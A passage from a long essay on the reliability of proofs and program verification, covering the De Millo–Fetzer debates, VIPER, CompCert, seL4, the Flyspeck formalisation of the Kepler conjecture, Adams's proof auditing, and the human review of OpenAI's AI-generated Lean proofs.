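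W. D. Maurer, who worked on verification, answered the essay point by point in the same collection. He accepted that no proof can show that a specification is what the users wanted. A verified program might still send out a cheque for $0.00 if its specification did not forbid this. But he denied that this limit makes it worthless to prove that a program meets its specification.

Maurer also described a program proof that somebody had been eager to share. A colleague could not work out why a short sorting program always stops. The program compares neighbouring numbers in a list of 100. If they are in order, it moves one place to the right. If not, it swaps them and moves one place to the left, or to the right if it is already at the left-hand end. Since it can move in both directions, it might seem able to run for ever.

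A standard way to rule this out is to find a whole number that never drops below zero and gets smaller at every step. Maurer had left his colleague's office and was about a mile down the road when he saw the answer. Let I be the program's position in the list, and let U be the number of pairs in the whole list, neighbours or not, that are in the wrong order. Then use

2U − I + 99

If the program makes no swap, U stays the same and I rises by 1, so the total falls by 1. A swap lowers U by 1 and therefore 2U by 2. If the program then moves left, I also falls by 1, so the total falls by 1. At the left-hand end it moves right instead, and the total falls by 3. The position is at most 99 whenever the program makes a comparison, so the total cannot become negative, and the program has to stop. Maurer rushed back to tell his colleague. According to De Millo and colleagues, anyone who ran into the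 hall with a program proof would soon become "a social pariah".

A proof about a dozen lines of code reveals little about software as large as an operating system, and Maurer agreed that people would not read the formal proofs of big programs. He compared a verifier to a compiler. People trust a compiler without reading the machine instructions it produces, and Maurer hoped that they would come to trust verifiers in the same way.

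Another correspondent, Richard Hill, doubted that proofs addressed the most expensive mistakes. In his experience of statistical software, bad specifications cost far more than bugs. He cited a survey of 69 organisations, which spent 48% of their personnel hours on maintaining and enhancing software. Emergency fixes and routine debugging took 17% of that time, or about 8% of all hours. This is a fair argument about business software, but it carries less weight for aircraft, where a bug that is quick to fix could kill everyone on board before anyone finds it.

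### How well mathematicians catch errors

De Millo and colleagues' argument relied on mathematicians finding one another's mistakes. The classification of finite simple groups, for which Axiom recently announced a machine-checked proof, shows how long that can take. Asperti, Geuvers and Natarajan (2009) write in *Social processes, program verification and all that* that about a hundred authors produced the original proof, which filled more than 10,000 pages in some 500 articles.

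Daniel Gorenstein, who had done most to organise the work, announced in the early 1980s that it was complete. But the part on "quasithin" groups depended on a long, unfinished manuscript by Geoffrey Mason that was never published. Michael Aschbacher and Stephen Smith filled the gap in 2004 with a proof of roughly 1,200 pages.

For two decades other mathematicians used the classification as an established theorem. By the standards of the 1979 paper, this use should have raised confidence in the theorem, and perhaps it did. If the list had left out a group, somebody might have run into a contradiction. But using a true theorem cannot reveal a hole in its proof. Only someone who examined the part about quasithin groups could find this hole, and few people had the training. The social process did eventually lead to a repair, because two specialists were willing to write more than a thousand pages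 about a result that most of their colleagues already believed.

Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture was a harder case, because the experts disagreed about whether there was a gap at all. The conjecture concerns whole numbers with no common factor for which a + b = c. Multiply together the different primes that divide a, b or c, and call the result r. For 1 + 8 = 9 the primes are 2 and 3, so r is 6, which is smaller than c. The conjecture implies that such cases are limited. For any ε greater than 0, only finitely many of these sums satisfy

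c > r^(1+ε)

Mochizuki released his proof in 2012. It was about 500 pages long and relied on a theory he had developed largely by himself. In 2018 Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix reported a flaw that they thought nobody could repair. Mochizuki replied that they had misunderstood the theory. A journal run by his own institute published the proof in 2021. By then mathematicians had read, discussed and refereed the work, but they still disagreed about it.

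In 2019 Lipton doubted that a formal proof would settle the dispute over Mochizuki's proof, but thought that one with a clear explanation might. One of his readers added that nobody can formalise an argument without first understanding it well. This is a real obstacle, because someone would have to write out the disputed step in full. But if Mochizuki's supporters did so and a proof assistant accepted it, the critics would have to find fault with the definitions or the checker, which would be a much narrower dispute. If nobody managed to write it out, that would settle less, since it might only mean that too few people had tried.

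### Fetzer and the physical machine

The philosopher James Fetzer made a different objection. His *Program verification* (1988) distinguishes an algorithm, which is a logical structure, from a program, which produces physical effects when a machine runs it. Logic can establish the properties of an algorithm but can't guarantee what a machine will do, because that depends on facts about the machine that people can learn only from experience. Fetzer therefore concludes that a completely reliable guarantee of a program's performance is "not even a theoretical possibility".

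Ten researchers called Fetzer's article "ill-informed, irresponsible, and dangerous" in a letter printed in Communications of the ACM's *Editorial Process Verification* (1989). They accused him of attacking a goal that nobody in the field had. He replied that Dijkstra and Tony Hoare, another pioneer of verification, had written as if proofs could provide certainty. He also denied calling verification useless. He objected to people who pursued it believing it could guarantee how a program would perform.

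Fetzer was right that a proof cannot make it certain how a physical machine will behave, but his argument applies equally to bridges and aircraft, and it does not settle how much confidence a proof can justify. A proof that rules out design mistakes is strong evidence that a system will work if most failures come from such mistakes, but it adds little if most come from worn-out parts or false assumptions about the surroundings. Only experience with verified systems could show which causes were more common.

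### What VIPER's designers had proved

The Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, part of Britain's Ministry of Defence, designed the VIPER microprocessor for uses in which an error could kill. Articles and marketing material in 1987 and 1988 claimed that the chip's design had been mathematically proved to meet its specification. NASA commissioned a review of that claim. In *Report on the Formal Specification and Partial Verification of the VIPER Microprocessor*, Brock and Hunt (1991) concluded that the evidence did not support it.

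The designers had described VIPER at four levels. The top level gave the effect of each instruction, the second the stages by which the chip carried out an instruction, the third its main blocks, and the fourth its logic gates. The plan was to prove that each lower level correctly implemented the one above, which would show that the gates produced the effects specified at the top.

- **From the instructions to the stages.** A member of the design team worked out a proof by hand. Avra Cohn of Cambridge University later found errors in the description of the stages, so the hand proof had reached a false conclusion. In one place, the chip was supposed to check whether a new instruction was legal, but the description had it check the previous one. Cohn corrected the description and completed a machine-checked proof, which took six months and more than a million elementary steps. The final argument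 for VIPER then bypassed this level altogether.
- **From the instructions to the blocks.** Cohn worked out what the blocks would do for every type of instruction, but did not prove that the results matched the top level. The design team looked through them informally and found no obvious errors.
- **From the blocks to the gates.** The team relied on simulation with more than 6,000 patterns of inputs, and never proved that these covered every case. The unit that did the arithmetic was too big for this method. They tested it in four-bit slices and used ordinary engineering arguments for the full 32 bits.

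Someone had also translated the description of the blocks by hand from one formal language into another, with no proof that the two versions agreed. The top-level specification was also incomplete. It did not mention that VIPER was meant to halt if its memory took too long to respond, and it did not connect the chip's addition circuit with ordinary addition of positive and negative numbers. A programmer therefore could not have used the specification to prove that a program added correctly.

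None of this meant that VIPER chips malfunctioned. The errors Cohn found were not in the manufactured devices, and the team's simulations had caught design mistakes that ordinary simulation would almost certainly have missed. John Kershaw, who led the project, wrote in a foreword to the review that he was confident in the chip, but he conceded that, as Fetzer and others had pointed out, nobody could strictly claim to have proved a physical device correct. This concession missed the main problem, because the missing steps that Brock and Hunt identified were mostly in the mathematics and could be filled in without solving any problem about the physical world.

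MacKenzie (1991) argues in *The fangs of the VIPER* that the controversy revealed a fundamental disagreement about what "proof" means. The controversy also led Charter Technologies, which sold development tools for VIPER, to sue the Ministry of Defence, alleging among other things that the Ministry had misrepresented the chip as proved. Charter went into liquidation before a court could decide the case. A minister told the UK Parliament that the liquidators had made no representations to the Ministry.

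The claim that VIPER was proved rested on one finished machine proof that the final argument did not use, one unfinished proof, and a set of simulations. A buyer who heard only the word "proved" could not have known this. The word was useful only to someone who asked which statement the designers had proved, and about which description of the chip.

### Verified software under test

CompCert, a compiler for the programming language C, was a better test because other people could run it and try to make it fail. Xavier Leroy's team used Coq to write much of it and to prove that its output behaves as the original program specifies. When University of Utah researchers tested CompCert in the early 2010s, the proof did not cover some steps at the beginning and end of compilation, such as reading the text of a C program.

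Their tool, Csmith, generated random C programs and ran each one through several compilers. If the resulting machine code gave different answers, at least one compiler was wrong. Csmith found bugs in every compiler the researchers tried, but none in the verified part of CompCert. A reader of Lipton's post quoted the researchers as saying that the version of CompCert available in early 2011 was the only compiler in which Csmith could not find errors that produced wrong code, even after "about six CPU-years" of searching.

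This is strong evidence because the same tests kept finding errors elsewhere. If CompCert's verified part had contained similar errors at a similar rate, Csmith would very probably have found some. The proof may not explain the whole difference, since CompCert was also simpler than the most widely used compilers and performed fewer optimizations. But the bugs Csmith found in earlier versions of CompCert were outside the verified part, which is hard to explain by simplicity alone.

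Two years before that study appeared, Gerwin Klein and colleagues in Australia had completed a proof about seL4, a small operating-system kernel. This kind of kernel, unrelated to the kernel of a proof assistant, is the core program that controls a computer's hardware and divides it among other programs. The proof, written in Isabelle, showed that seL4's C code behaves as its specification says. The code was about 8,700 lines long and the proof about 200,000, or roughly 23 lines of proof for each line of code. That is about a third of the ratio that Dijkstra had dismissed as a caricature.

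The work took around 20 person-years, including the development of tools and libraries that later projects could use. The team stated that the proof assumed the compiler translated the C code correctly and that about 600 lines of assembly code, the start-up code and the hardware all worked as expected. Stating these assumptions meant that others could try to eliminate them. Researchers later extended the proof to the machine code, which removed the need to trust the compiler for at least one family of processors.

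Proofs that a program is correct can rest on false assumptions, as Pedro Fonseca and colleagues showed in 2017. They examined three distributed systems, which run on several computers that have to keep working together when messages are late or lost. The developers had proved that the systems followed their protocols correctly. Fonseca's team found 16 bugs by reading and testing the code, none of them in the protocols. Some could crash a server or make it return wrong answers. Most of the bugs were in the unverified code that connected each program to the network and the file system, and the others were in specifications and in the tools used to check the proofs.

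Unverified distributed systems do have protocol errors, which are among the hardest to find by testing, so the proofs seem to have worked. For reviewers of a verified system, an hour spent on the connecting code or the specification is therefore likely to reveal more than an hour rereading the protocol.

### What became of the predictions

De Millo and colleagues wrote that a verifier's message "will never read 'VERIFIED'" for a real program. CompCert and seL4 disproved that. The other verified compilers and hardware components that Asperti and colleagues had listed by 2009 also disproved it, in a smaller way.

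The argument from length failed too. De Millo and colleagues had cited an estimate that a formal proof of one of the mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan's conjectures would take 2,000 pages, even if it assumed a good deal of standard mathematics. A proof from first principles would be almost inconceivably long. But a formal proof does not have to start from first principles. Once a proof assistant has checked a theorem, any later proof can use it in a single step, just as a programmer can call a subroutine without rewriting it. Maurer had made the same point about programs in 1979, noting that the proof about a subroutine still holds if a change leaves that subroutine alone.

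In 1979, De Millo and colleagues argued against verification using an analogy between mathematics and programming, in which a theorem corresponds to a specification and a proof to a program. Asperti and colleagues found this ironic. Logicians already had a precise version of the analogy, now called the Curry–Howard correspondence, and it became the basis for one of the main ways of verifying programs. In many programming languages every piece of data has a type, such as "whole number" or "list", and the compiler rejects a program that confuses them. If the type system is rich enough, a type can express a whole specification, such as "a function that takes any list and returns the same items in order". A program of that type is a proof that the specification can be met, and checking the proof is the same operation as checking the type. Rocq and Lean both work on this principle.

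They believed an unread proof is worthless because they expected a proof both to certify that a statement is true and to explain why. Asperti and colleagues separate these two roles. A machine can certify the statement without anyone reading the proof, while people still look for explanations. Lipton was still defending the explanatory role in 2019, when he wrote that a great proof leads to new results. That is a good reason for mathematicians to want proofs they can understand, but someone who only needs to know whether a compiler works doesn't need to understand the proof.

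De Millo and colleagues also thought that fully automatic verification was impossible. For thirty years, the amount of work formal proofs took seemed to support this view. Asperti and colleagues quote a 2008 estimate by Thomas Hales that turning one page of a mathematics textbook into a form a machine could check took about a week. Another estimate put the work for an undergraduate mathematics course at 140 person-years.

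AI has quickly made it more practical to verify long proofs formally. OpenAI took 17 hours to verify in Lean a 166-page proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. Cook, in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that people would have needed 132,800 hours. This assumes that a textbook page takes 40 hours, in line with Hales's estimate, and that a research page takes 20 times as long. The multiplier is a guess, and hours on many computers aren't equivalent to hours of a person's work. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, few organisations would have paid people to do the work.

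Other parts of the 1979 paper have held up. Formal verification of large software systems was "still a rarity" in 2019, according to the computer scientist Harry Lewis, whom Lipton quotes. AI may change that by making proofs easy to produce, but the step from what people want to what the specification says will still be informal. Lipton was still asking in 2019, "Who proves that the specification is correct?" That step caused trouble for VIPER, whose specification left out safety features, and for the distributed systems that Fonseca's team examined.

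The evidence on the *Titanic* effect is mixed. Fonseca's findings partly fit the warning, because the systems failed where their surroundings broke an assumption, and a proof offers no protection there. But the study did not measure whether the proofs had made developers less careful. VIPER's designers, at least, had not become complacent. They gave the chip ways to detect its own faults and designed a later version to run in pairs, so that both processors would stop if their results differed.

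The prediction that no community could form around formal proofs now looks like the weakest. Mathlib's contributors don't have to read every step of one another's proofs, but they do read one another's definitions, generalise one another's theorems and reuse them constantly, which is most of what the 1977 paper said a theorem needs.

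## The Kepler conjecture and the Flyspeck project

The mathematician Thomas Hales turned to formal proof after twelve referees worked for years on his proof of the Kepler conjecture and could not certify it.

Thomas Hales's proof settled the Kepler conjecture, which says that no packing of equal-sized balls is denser than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. Johannes Kepler asserted this in 1611. Balls in the pyramid arrangement fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Stacking the same flat layers in other positions gives infinitely many equally dense packings.

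### How the 1998 proof works

The conjecture is hard to prove partly because a small cluster of balls can be packed more densely than the pyramid. A ball's cell is all the space closer to its centre than to any other ball's centre. In the pyramid, each cell has twelve diamond-shaped faces. But neighbours can also surround a ball so that its cell is a regular dodecahedron, which is smaller. Copies of that cell cannot fill space, so if one ball has a smaller cell, others must have larger ones. A proof has to divide space in a way that keeps track of these trade-offs.

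Hales and his student Samuel Ferguson found such a division and announced their proof in August 1998. It reduced the conjecture to a claim about one ball and its near neighbours. Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015), in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture*, give the simpler version of that claim used in a later form of the proof. Each ball has radius 1. A neighbour whose centre is at a distance t from the central one, where t is between 2 and 2.52, gets the score

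f(t) = (2.52 − t) / 0.52

A neighbour that touches the central ball scores 1, and one at distance 2.52 scores 0. The claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12. In the pyramid each ball touches exactly 12 others, so the total is 12.

Suppose some cluster breaks this rule. A mathematician can draw its neighbours as a graph, with a point for each neighbour and lines between some of the points. Hales proved that any such graph must meet a long list of conditions, and he called graphs that meet them "tame". A program then listed every tame graph, just over 5,000 in the original proof, so Hales had replaced infinitely many possible packings with a finite list.

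For each graph, Hales had to show that no real balls could form that pattern. The distances and angles would have to satisfy many inequalities at once, most of them nonlinear and so hard to solve together. Hales and colleagues illustrate how to get around this with a small example. Suppose x + x² ≤ 3 and x ≥ 2. If we replace x² with y and keep only the fact that y ≥ 4, then x + y must be at most 3 but also at least 6, so there is no solution. Ignoring how y depends on x can add solutions but cannot remove any, so the original inequalities have no solution either. The new inequalities are linear, and a standard method called linear programming can determine whether even large systems of them have a solution.

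The proof also needed nearly a thousand nonlinear inequalities, most with up to six variables, that hold over whole ranges of values. The programs proved these with interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges and always rounds outwards, so a rounding error cannot make a false inequality look true. To show that x − arctan x is positive for every x from 1 to 2, a program might subtract the largest arctangent, about 1.108, from the smallest x. The result is negative, which proves nothing. If the program splits the range at 1.5, the lower half gives at least 1 − 0.983 = 0.017 and the upper half gives a larger value, which proves the inequality. With six variables the number of pieces can become enormous, so Hales and Ferguson also used slopes to get sharper bounds from fewer pieces.

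### Twelve referees

The Kepler conjecture had a history of flawed proofs. In 1993 a journal published a 100-page proof by Wu-Yi Hsiang, then at Berkeley, and a year later Hales published explicit counterexamples to parts of the proof.

The *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, invited Hales to submit his proof. According to the online magazine Plus, it came with more than three gigabytes of computer code and data. Most journals use one to three referees, but the editor Robert MacPherson assigned twelve, led by Gábor Fejes Tóth. His father, László, had outlined a strategy for proving the conjecture in 1953 and was the first to suggest using computers.

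The referees wanted to know whether the programs did what the proof required. Running them again would have shown only that they produced the same output twice, and there was too much material to inspect in full. The referees held seminars lasting whole academic years, tested the results for consistency, reconstructed the reasoning behind each step and studied the assumptions and logic behind the code. Hales and colleagues quote the mathematician Jeffrey Lagarias, who wrote that detailed checks of many specific claims had found them "essentially correct in every case".

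According to Adams's *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016), the review took five years. Fejes Tóth then reported that the referees were 99% certain the proof was correct. They had found no errors, but they could not rule them out without checking every line of code. MacPherson told Hales that the referees would never be able to certify the proof "because they have run out of energy".

MacPherson also wondered whether a clearer manuscript would have led to a definite answer. Hales and Ferguson had submitted a series of papers that read like laboratory reports, with notation that changed from one to the next. MacPherson had asked them to edit the papers, but they did not want to spend another year on it. The referees therefore spent some of their effort on difficulties unrelated to the mathematics.

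### What the 99% could have meant

The 99% figure was a judgement rather than a calculation, and it could have referred to at least three claims. The first is that the Kepler conjecture is true, which most mathematicians already believed. The second is that Hales's approach works, so that anyone who found a mistake could repair it. The third is that every statement and every line of code was correct.

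Spot checks could not have supported 99% confidence in the third claim. If a proof has 1,000 independent steps, 99% confidence in all of them requires a chance of error of only about 1 in 100,000 for each. Checking a few hundred steps and finding no mistakes cannot show that the error rate is that low. But the computer steps were not independent, because the same algorithms proved most of the nonlinear inequalities. A referee who understood the algorithms learned something about all of those inequalities at once, but one unnoticed mistake in the algorithms could have undermined them all.

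Hales and Ferguson had reduced part of this risk by writing separate programs for the inequalities, one in C and one in C++, and comparing the results. This protected well against coding errors but less well against a mistake in the method, which they had developed together. According to American Scientist's *The Proof Is in the Packing*, Robert Connelly of Cornell University had suggested early on that checking such a proof might be more like replicating an experiment than reading it line by line. The referees did not rewrite the programs from scratch.

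The figure also depends on how good the referees were at finding errors. If they had started out 80% confident in the proof, they could have reached 99% only if they were about 25 times as likely to find nothing wrong with a sound proof as with an unsound one. Nobody knew whether they were that reliable, because nobody had tested them with planted errors. Still, their report was more useful than an ordinary acceptance, because it identified the part of the work that nobody had checked.

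### The journal's policy

The *Annals of Mathematics* published a shortened version of the proof in 2005, and another journal published it in full in 2006, nearly eight years after Hales had submitted it. When the *Annals* published its version, it also adopted a general policy on computer-assisted proofs, which is still on its *Editorial Board* page. The journal will consider such proofs for "exceptionally important" theorems. Referees check the human part in the traditional way; this part reduces the problem to one a computer can handle. They may not check the computer part line by line, but they examine how the authors guarded against errors.

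The policy says, for example, that interval arithmetic can eliminate rounding errors. Consistency checks and "transparent surveyable code" can reduce programming errors, and repeating calculations can reduce machine errors. Authors must also supply the code, its documentation and its output, which the journal keeps online.

The *Annals* uses "surveyable" in a weaker sense than Tymoczko did. Its policy calls code surveyable if an interested person can readily check that it is "essentially operating as claimed". The London Mathematical Society has adopted the same wording for its journals.

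This is a reasonable standard for work that nobody can read in full, but it bases acceptance on a judgement about the authors' methods, so a paper can meet it even if no interested person ever checks the code. The policy also depends on traditional refereeing being reliable for the human part, which Hales's own proof later gave reason to doubt.

### Flyspeck

In January 2003 Hales announced a project to write a formal proof of the Kepler conjecture. He named it Flyspeck, for the F, P and K in "formal proof of Kepler". Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that he started it out of frustration and "in an effort to bypass the referees", though he also expected formal proof to become important throughout mathematics. He correctly estimated that it would take 20 person-years.

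The project grew into a collaboration with centres in Pittsburgh, Munich and Hanoi. Hales split the text of the proof into around 700 lemmas, or intermediate results, and offered a cash bounty for each. Contributors did not have to trust one another's mathematics, because the proof assistant would reject any lemma that didn't follow.

At first, according to *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009), the Flyspeck project used three proof assistants: HOL Light for the text of the proof, Coq for the nonlinear inequalities, and Isabelle for the graphs and linear programs. In the end, the project did everything except the graphs in HOL Light, whose kernel is only a few hundred lines long.

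Hales kept changing the proof during the formalisation. His revised text had grown to nearly 600 pages, and he feared it would reach 1,000. Then in 2007 Christian Marchal found a new way to divide space, which made the text much shorter but the calculations longer. Inspired by Gonthier's formal proof of the four-colour theorem, Hales also replaced ordinary graphs with a more convenient structure. Each week he asked himself whether it would help more to formalise the existing proof or to improve it, and until shortly before the end he always decided to improve it.

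The team announced the finished proof on 10 August 2014 (Hales, Solovyev and Hoang 2014). The proof scripts run to about 500,000 lines. A laptop can check the main part in about five hours, but the nonlinear inequalities took about 5,000 processor-hours on Microsoft's cloud. Alexey Solovyev, who was responsible for the inequalities, had to make HOL Light derive even simple arithmetic from logical rules because the team would not rely on the processor's arithmetic. The official account did not appear in a journal until 2017. A panellist in *Machine-Assisted Proofs* (2018) remarked that the original proof had spent seven years in refereeing without being completely checked, and that the formal proof still took three.

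### The errors it exposed

The team corrected hundreds of small errors. The most serious error was in the "main estimate", the most technically difficult part of the original text, and Hales and five colleagues published a correction. That error was in the human part of the proof, which the *Annals* policy leaves to traditional refereeing, and it was worse than any found in the computer's work. In the proof of the four-colour theorem, too, the worst error found was in the part that people could read.

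Formalising the list of graphs also exposed a bug in the original Java program, in a shortcut that used symmetry to save time. The 1998 calculation had never triggered the bug, so the original list was correct and checking it could not have revealed the problem. But the bug caused two graphs to go missing from an early draft of the revised proof, and each was a possible counterexample that nobody would have examined.

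Hales and colleagues point out that Flyspeck's formal proof follows the revised text, so it did not verify the original proof. The referees were right that the conjecture was true and that the general approach worked, but wrong if they meant that every detail was correct. Nobody has formally checked whether the 1998 programs had other bugs, and there is now little reason to do so.

### Auditing a proof from an untrusted author

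A project of 500,000 lines could still have proved the wrong theorem or relied on a flaw in the software. At least three groups, including an anonymous referee, had rerun all the calculations, but rerunning a proof does not reveal a bad definition in it.

Adams, who had helped manage Flyspeck, argued that someone should audit formal proofs too, and that the mathematicians who used them had no accepted way to do it. He wanted the auditor to build a "correctness case", modelled on the safety case that engineers prepare for dangerous equipment. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. He also wanted the auditor to assume that the people who produced the proof might be dishonest. A contributor paid by the lemma might exploit a known flaw to get paid, and a manager might exploit one to finish on time.

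To show how hard it is to catch such an author by reading, Adams printed a page of Flyspeck's code that he had secretly altered. The original lemma gives a formula for the sine of an angle and contains a squared term. Adams changed the square to a fourth power, which makes the lemma false, and HOL Light accepted the altered version.

The trick relied on *eval*, a harmless-looking function that was part of the Flyspeck code. It uses a feature of the programming language OCaml that makes the computer treat one kind of data as another. Adams entered the false equation x⁴ = x² as ordinary data, then used *eval* to pass it off as a theorem that HOL Light had already proved. The word "eval" appears more than 30 other times in the scripts with a different, harmless meaning, so even an auditor who knew about the function could easily have missed this use.

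HOL Light can also display a true theorem in a misleading way. It writes "for all y" as "!y." and "there exists an x" as "?x.", and it lets users give variables very odd names. Adams named one variable "!y. y" and proved that some number is equal to it, which is trivial. On the screen the theorem reads

?x. !y. y = x

A mathematician would take this to mean that all numbers are equal. Every step of the proof is valid and the software has recorded the statement correctly, but the way the statement looks is misleading.

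Adams's solution is to avoid reading the scripts. A modified version of the proof assistant records each elementary step, and a second, simpler system replays the steps and accepts only those that follow from its own rules. Tricks in the scripts don't affect the second system, because it never runs them. The altered sine lemma would have failed earlier, at the recording stage.

That leaves a short list for a person to read in the second system:

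- the display settings, which affect how formulas look on the screen
- the axioms, in case someone has added one that makes false statements provable
- the final theorem, with every definition it uses, and every definition those use in turn

Flyspeck's final theorem is short enough for this to be practical. It represents a packing by the set V of the balls' centres, any two of which must be at least 2 apart. For every packing V there must be a number c such that, for every r ≥ 1,

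number of centres within distance r of the origin ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²

An auditor has to decide whether this inequality states the Kepler conjecture. Dividing by r³ turns the left side into the density of the balls inside a large sphere, apart from small effects at its edge. The right side becomes π/√18 + c/r, which approaches π/√18 as the sphere grows. The extra term is necessary because a single ball can completely fill a sphere of radius 1. The team left volume out of the statement so that readers would have fewer definitions to check. They also proved a separate theorem that basic terms such as distance and square root had their usual properties.

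Adams carried out part of such an audit himself. He replayed the main text of the proof in HOL Light and in HOL Zero, a system designed to be trustworthy and to display formulas unambiguously. Both gave the same final theorem, and neither showed any added axioms. He read the definition of a packing but did not work through the others. He acknowledged that he was not independent, since he had worked on Flyspeck, and HOL Zero was his own program.

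The replay in HOL Zero checked that the Kepler conjecture is true if three sets of calculations are correct. It did not check the calculations, which the team had verified separately, so Hales and colleagues made too strong a claim when they wrote that the replay "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof". Adams thought that importing everything into one system might take a month of computing and a good deal of new programming.

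The team proved in Isabelle that the list of graphs was complete, then translated that statement into HOL Light by hand and used it there as an assumption. The Isabelle version defines a planar graph as any graph that a certain algorithm can produce, and a reader cannot easily tell that this matches the usual mathematical meaning. The team wrote a HOL Light proof connecting this definition with a more standard one, but in 2024 Hales still called the hand translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

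### Hales's judgement in 2026

In 2015 Hales and colleagues judged a formal proof in HOL Light to be "more reliable by orders of magnitude" than a peer-reviewed one. They gave no measured error rates for either, but Flyspeck did find faults in a proof that twelve referees had examined. This supports the claim that formal proofs are more reliable, but doesn't show by how much. In October 2026 Hales wrote that what matters to him about mathematics is its consistency and its "unparalleled reliability".

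By then, producing such a proof no longer took decades. In March 2026 the company Math Inc. used AI to formalise the solution of the sphere-packing problem in 24 dimensions, about a week after announcing that it had finished the eight-dimensional case. The 24-dimensional proof was about 500,000 lines long, as long as Flyspeck, and pruning later reduced it to about 200,000. An auditor using Adams's method would still have to read the final statement and its definitions, however quickly the proof had been written.

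Hales began his discussion of Lean's reliability with its logic. In a 1997 paper, Benjamin Werner showed how to translate ordinary set theory into the kind of logic Lean uses, and how to translate a version of that logic back into set theory with some extra axioms. A contradiction in that version would therefore give a contradiction in the extended set theory, and few mathematicians expect to find one there. Werner's result is a good reason to trust the rules, but it cannot show that a program applies them correctly, and the kernel bug that Kumar found in July was a failure of the program. In November, the Xena blog published four questions to ask about any theorem whose only guarantee is that Lean has checked it.

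## OpenAI's AI-written theorems and the people who checked them

Hales and his collaborators spent more than a decade turning a human proof into one that a machine could check. On 1 August 2026 OpenAI published ten results on problems that had been open for at least ten years. An unreleased version of its Astra model found the arguments, people used the same model to write them up, and the model then formalized each one in Lean. The problems include how densely balls can fill high-dimensional space, which is related to the Kepler conjecture.

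According to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, finding the solutions would have cost about $2,000 at the prices of an existing model. That figure leaves out the failures, since Noam Brown of OpenAI said the company had tried other major problems without success, as quoted by the newsletter writer thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*.

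OpenAI took responsibility for the proofs' correctness, but the evidence that they are correct is in the Lean files. Quartz (2026) reported that these files cover the main results and contain no *sorry*, the word that marks an unproved step.

OpenAI had already found it hard to judge such proofs by reading them when it tried ten research-level problems set by specialists in February. It warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was "hard to establish without expert review". After criticism from experts and others, it reassessed one attempt that had at first seemed likely to be correct.

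### Eighteen assessments

Mikołaj and Krzysztof Sienicki organised a public review of the August results. *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) summarises the 18 assessments in the collection as of 27 August. The reviewers found no confirmed, substantive error in a main result that still stands, but they covered the ten chapters unevenly.

| Chapter | Assessments | What the reviewers left open |
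|---|---|---|
| 1. Sphere packing | 2 | They did not rederive all the analytic estimates |
| 2. Binary and spherical codes | 2 | Some steps need a specialist in representation theory |
| 3. Non-sofic groups | 2 | Conventions and nested parameters need careful matching |
| 4. Connes's rigidity conjecture | 1 | Nobody else's assessment backs up the only one |
| 5. Computing the permanent | 3 | How much of the method is new |
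| 6. Quantum parallel repetition | 1 | Nothing specific, after they withdrew an objection |
| 7. Closest vector problem | 2 | Some calculations are very compressed |
| 8. Ehrhart's volume conjecture | 2 | Several analytic steps |
| 9. Multicolour Ramsey numbers | 1 | Nobody else's assessment backs up the only one |
| 10. Extremal graph theory | 2 | One calculation lacks its intermediate steps |

The 18 favourable reports did not necessarily come from 18 independent reviewers. The project also accepted AI-led analyses, provided that a person checked them and took responsibility. Sienicki and Sienicki leave a report unclassified where the record doesn't show how much an AI contributed. Without that information, the 18 reports are hard to weigh, because an AI reviewer may share the errors of the model that wrote the proofs.

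The summary uses four outcomes for a step that a reviewer has looked at and not simply accepted:

- **Confirmed error.** The reviewer has established a false statement, an invalid inference or a violated condition, or has found a counterexample that others can reproduce.
- **Unresolved gap.** The proof needs the step but does not justify it well enough for anyone to verify it.
- **Expository omission.** The manuscript skips a derivation that a reader can supply without changing the claim.
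- **Verification incomplete.** The reviewer did not check deeply enough to judge either way.

The last outcome is the most useful addition, because it can easily be missed in an ordinary favourable report. One reviewer of Chapter 1 recalculated its central constant, ½ log₂(2π/e), or about 0.604, but declined to vouch for every estimate around it. That report is more useful than a general statement of confidence to someone deciding where to spend another week of checking.

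All this is one team's reading of the record. Sienicki and Sienicki say they are not independent of it, because they ran the project and contributed to the assessment of Chapter 6. They also used AI to help write and check their article. As with Hales's referees, nobody tested these reviewers with planted errors.

### A missing overbar and an unfinished check

Chapter 6 concerns games in which two players cooperate, possibly with the help of quantum entanglement. They play n rounds at once, and the theorem says that their chance of winning every round falls exponentially as n grows. The proof considers a set D of rounds that the players have won and asks about the others. One lemma uses the condition

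(1 / (n − |D|)) Σ P(W̄ᵢ | W_D) > δ

where the sum covers the rounds outside D. Wᵢ means that the players win round i, and the bar above it means that they don't. The condition therefore says that their average chance of losing one of the remaining rounds is greater than δ.

One objection in an early assessment was that the lemma had winning and losing the wrong way round. But PDF text-extraction software had dropped the bar from the formula, which turned the chance of losing into the chance of winning. The objection made sense for the altered formula and could even have supported a counterexample to it. The mistake became clear when someone looked at the typeset page. Sienicki and Sienicki withdrew the objection and kept a public record of the reason.

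The false alarm did little harm because someone went back to the source. The opposite mistake, where a lost bar makes a wrong formula look right, would be harder to catch because reviewers have less reason to check the original when they find nothing to object to. A researcher who approves a training recipe after reading only a converted or summarised version of the results could miss a flaw in the same way.

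Chapter 8 proves Ehrhart's volume conjecture, which gives the largest possible volume of a convex body whose centre of mass is the only point inside it with whole-number coordinates. Neither reviewer confirmed an error, but one recommended minor revision and the other major revision. The stricter reviewer thought that several passages were too compressed to verify independently, including one about how certain quantities behave in the limit and one about when a positivity result applies. Sienicki and Sienicki classify the chapter as incompletely verified and refuse to average the two recommendations. This seems right, because the milder recommendation does not supply the missing steps.

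If the formal statement matches what mathematicians mean by Ehrhart's conjecture, the Lean proof shows that the theorem is true, whichever reviewer is right about the manuscript. Their disagreement then leaves open only whether the written argument also proves it.

### Specialists, rival proofs and later theorems

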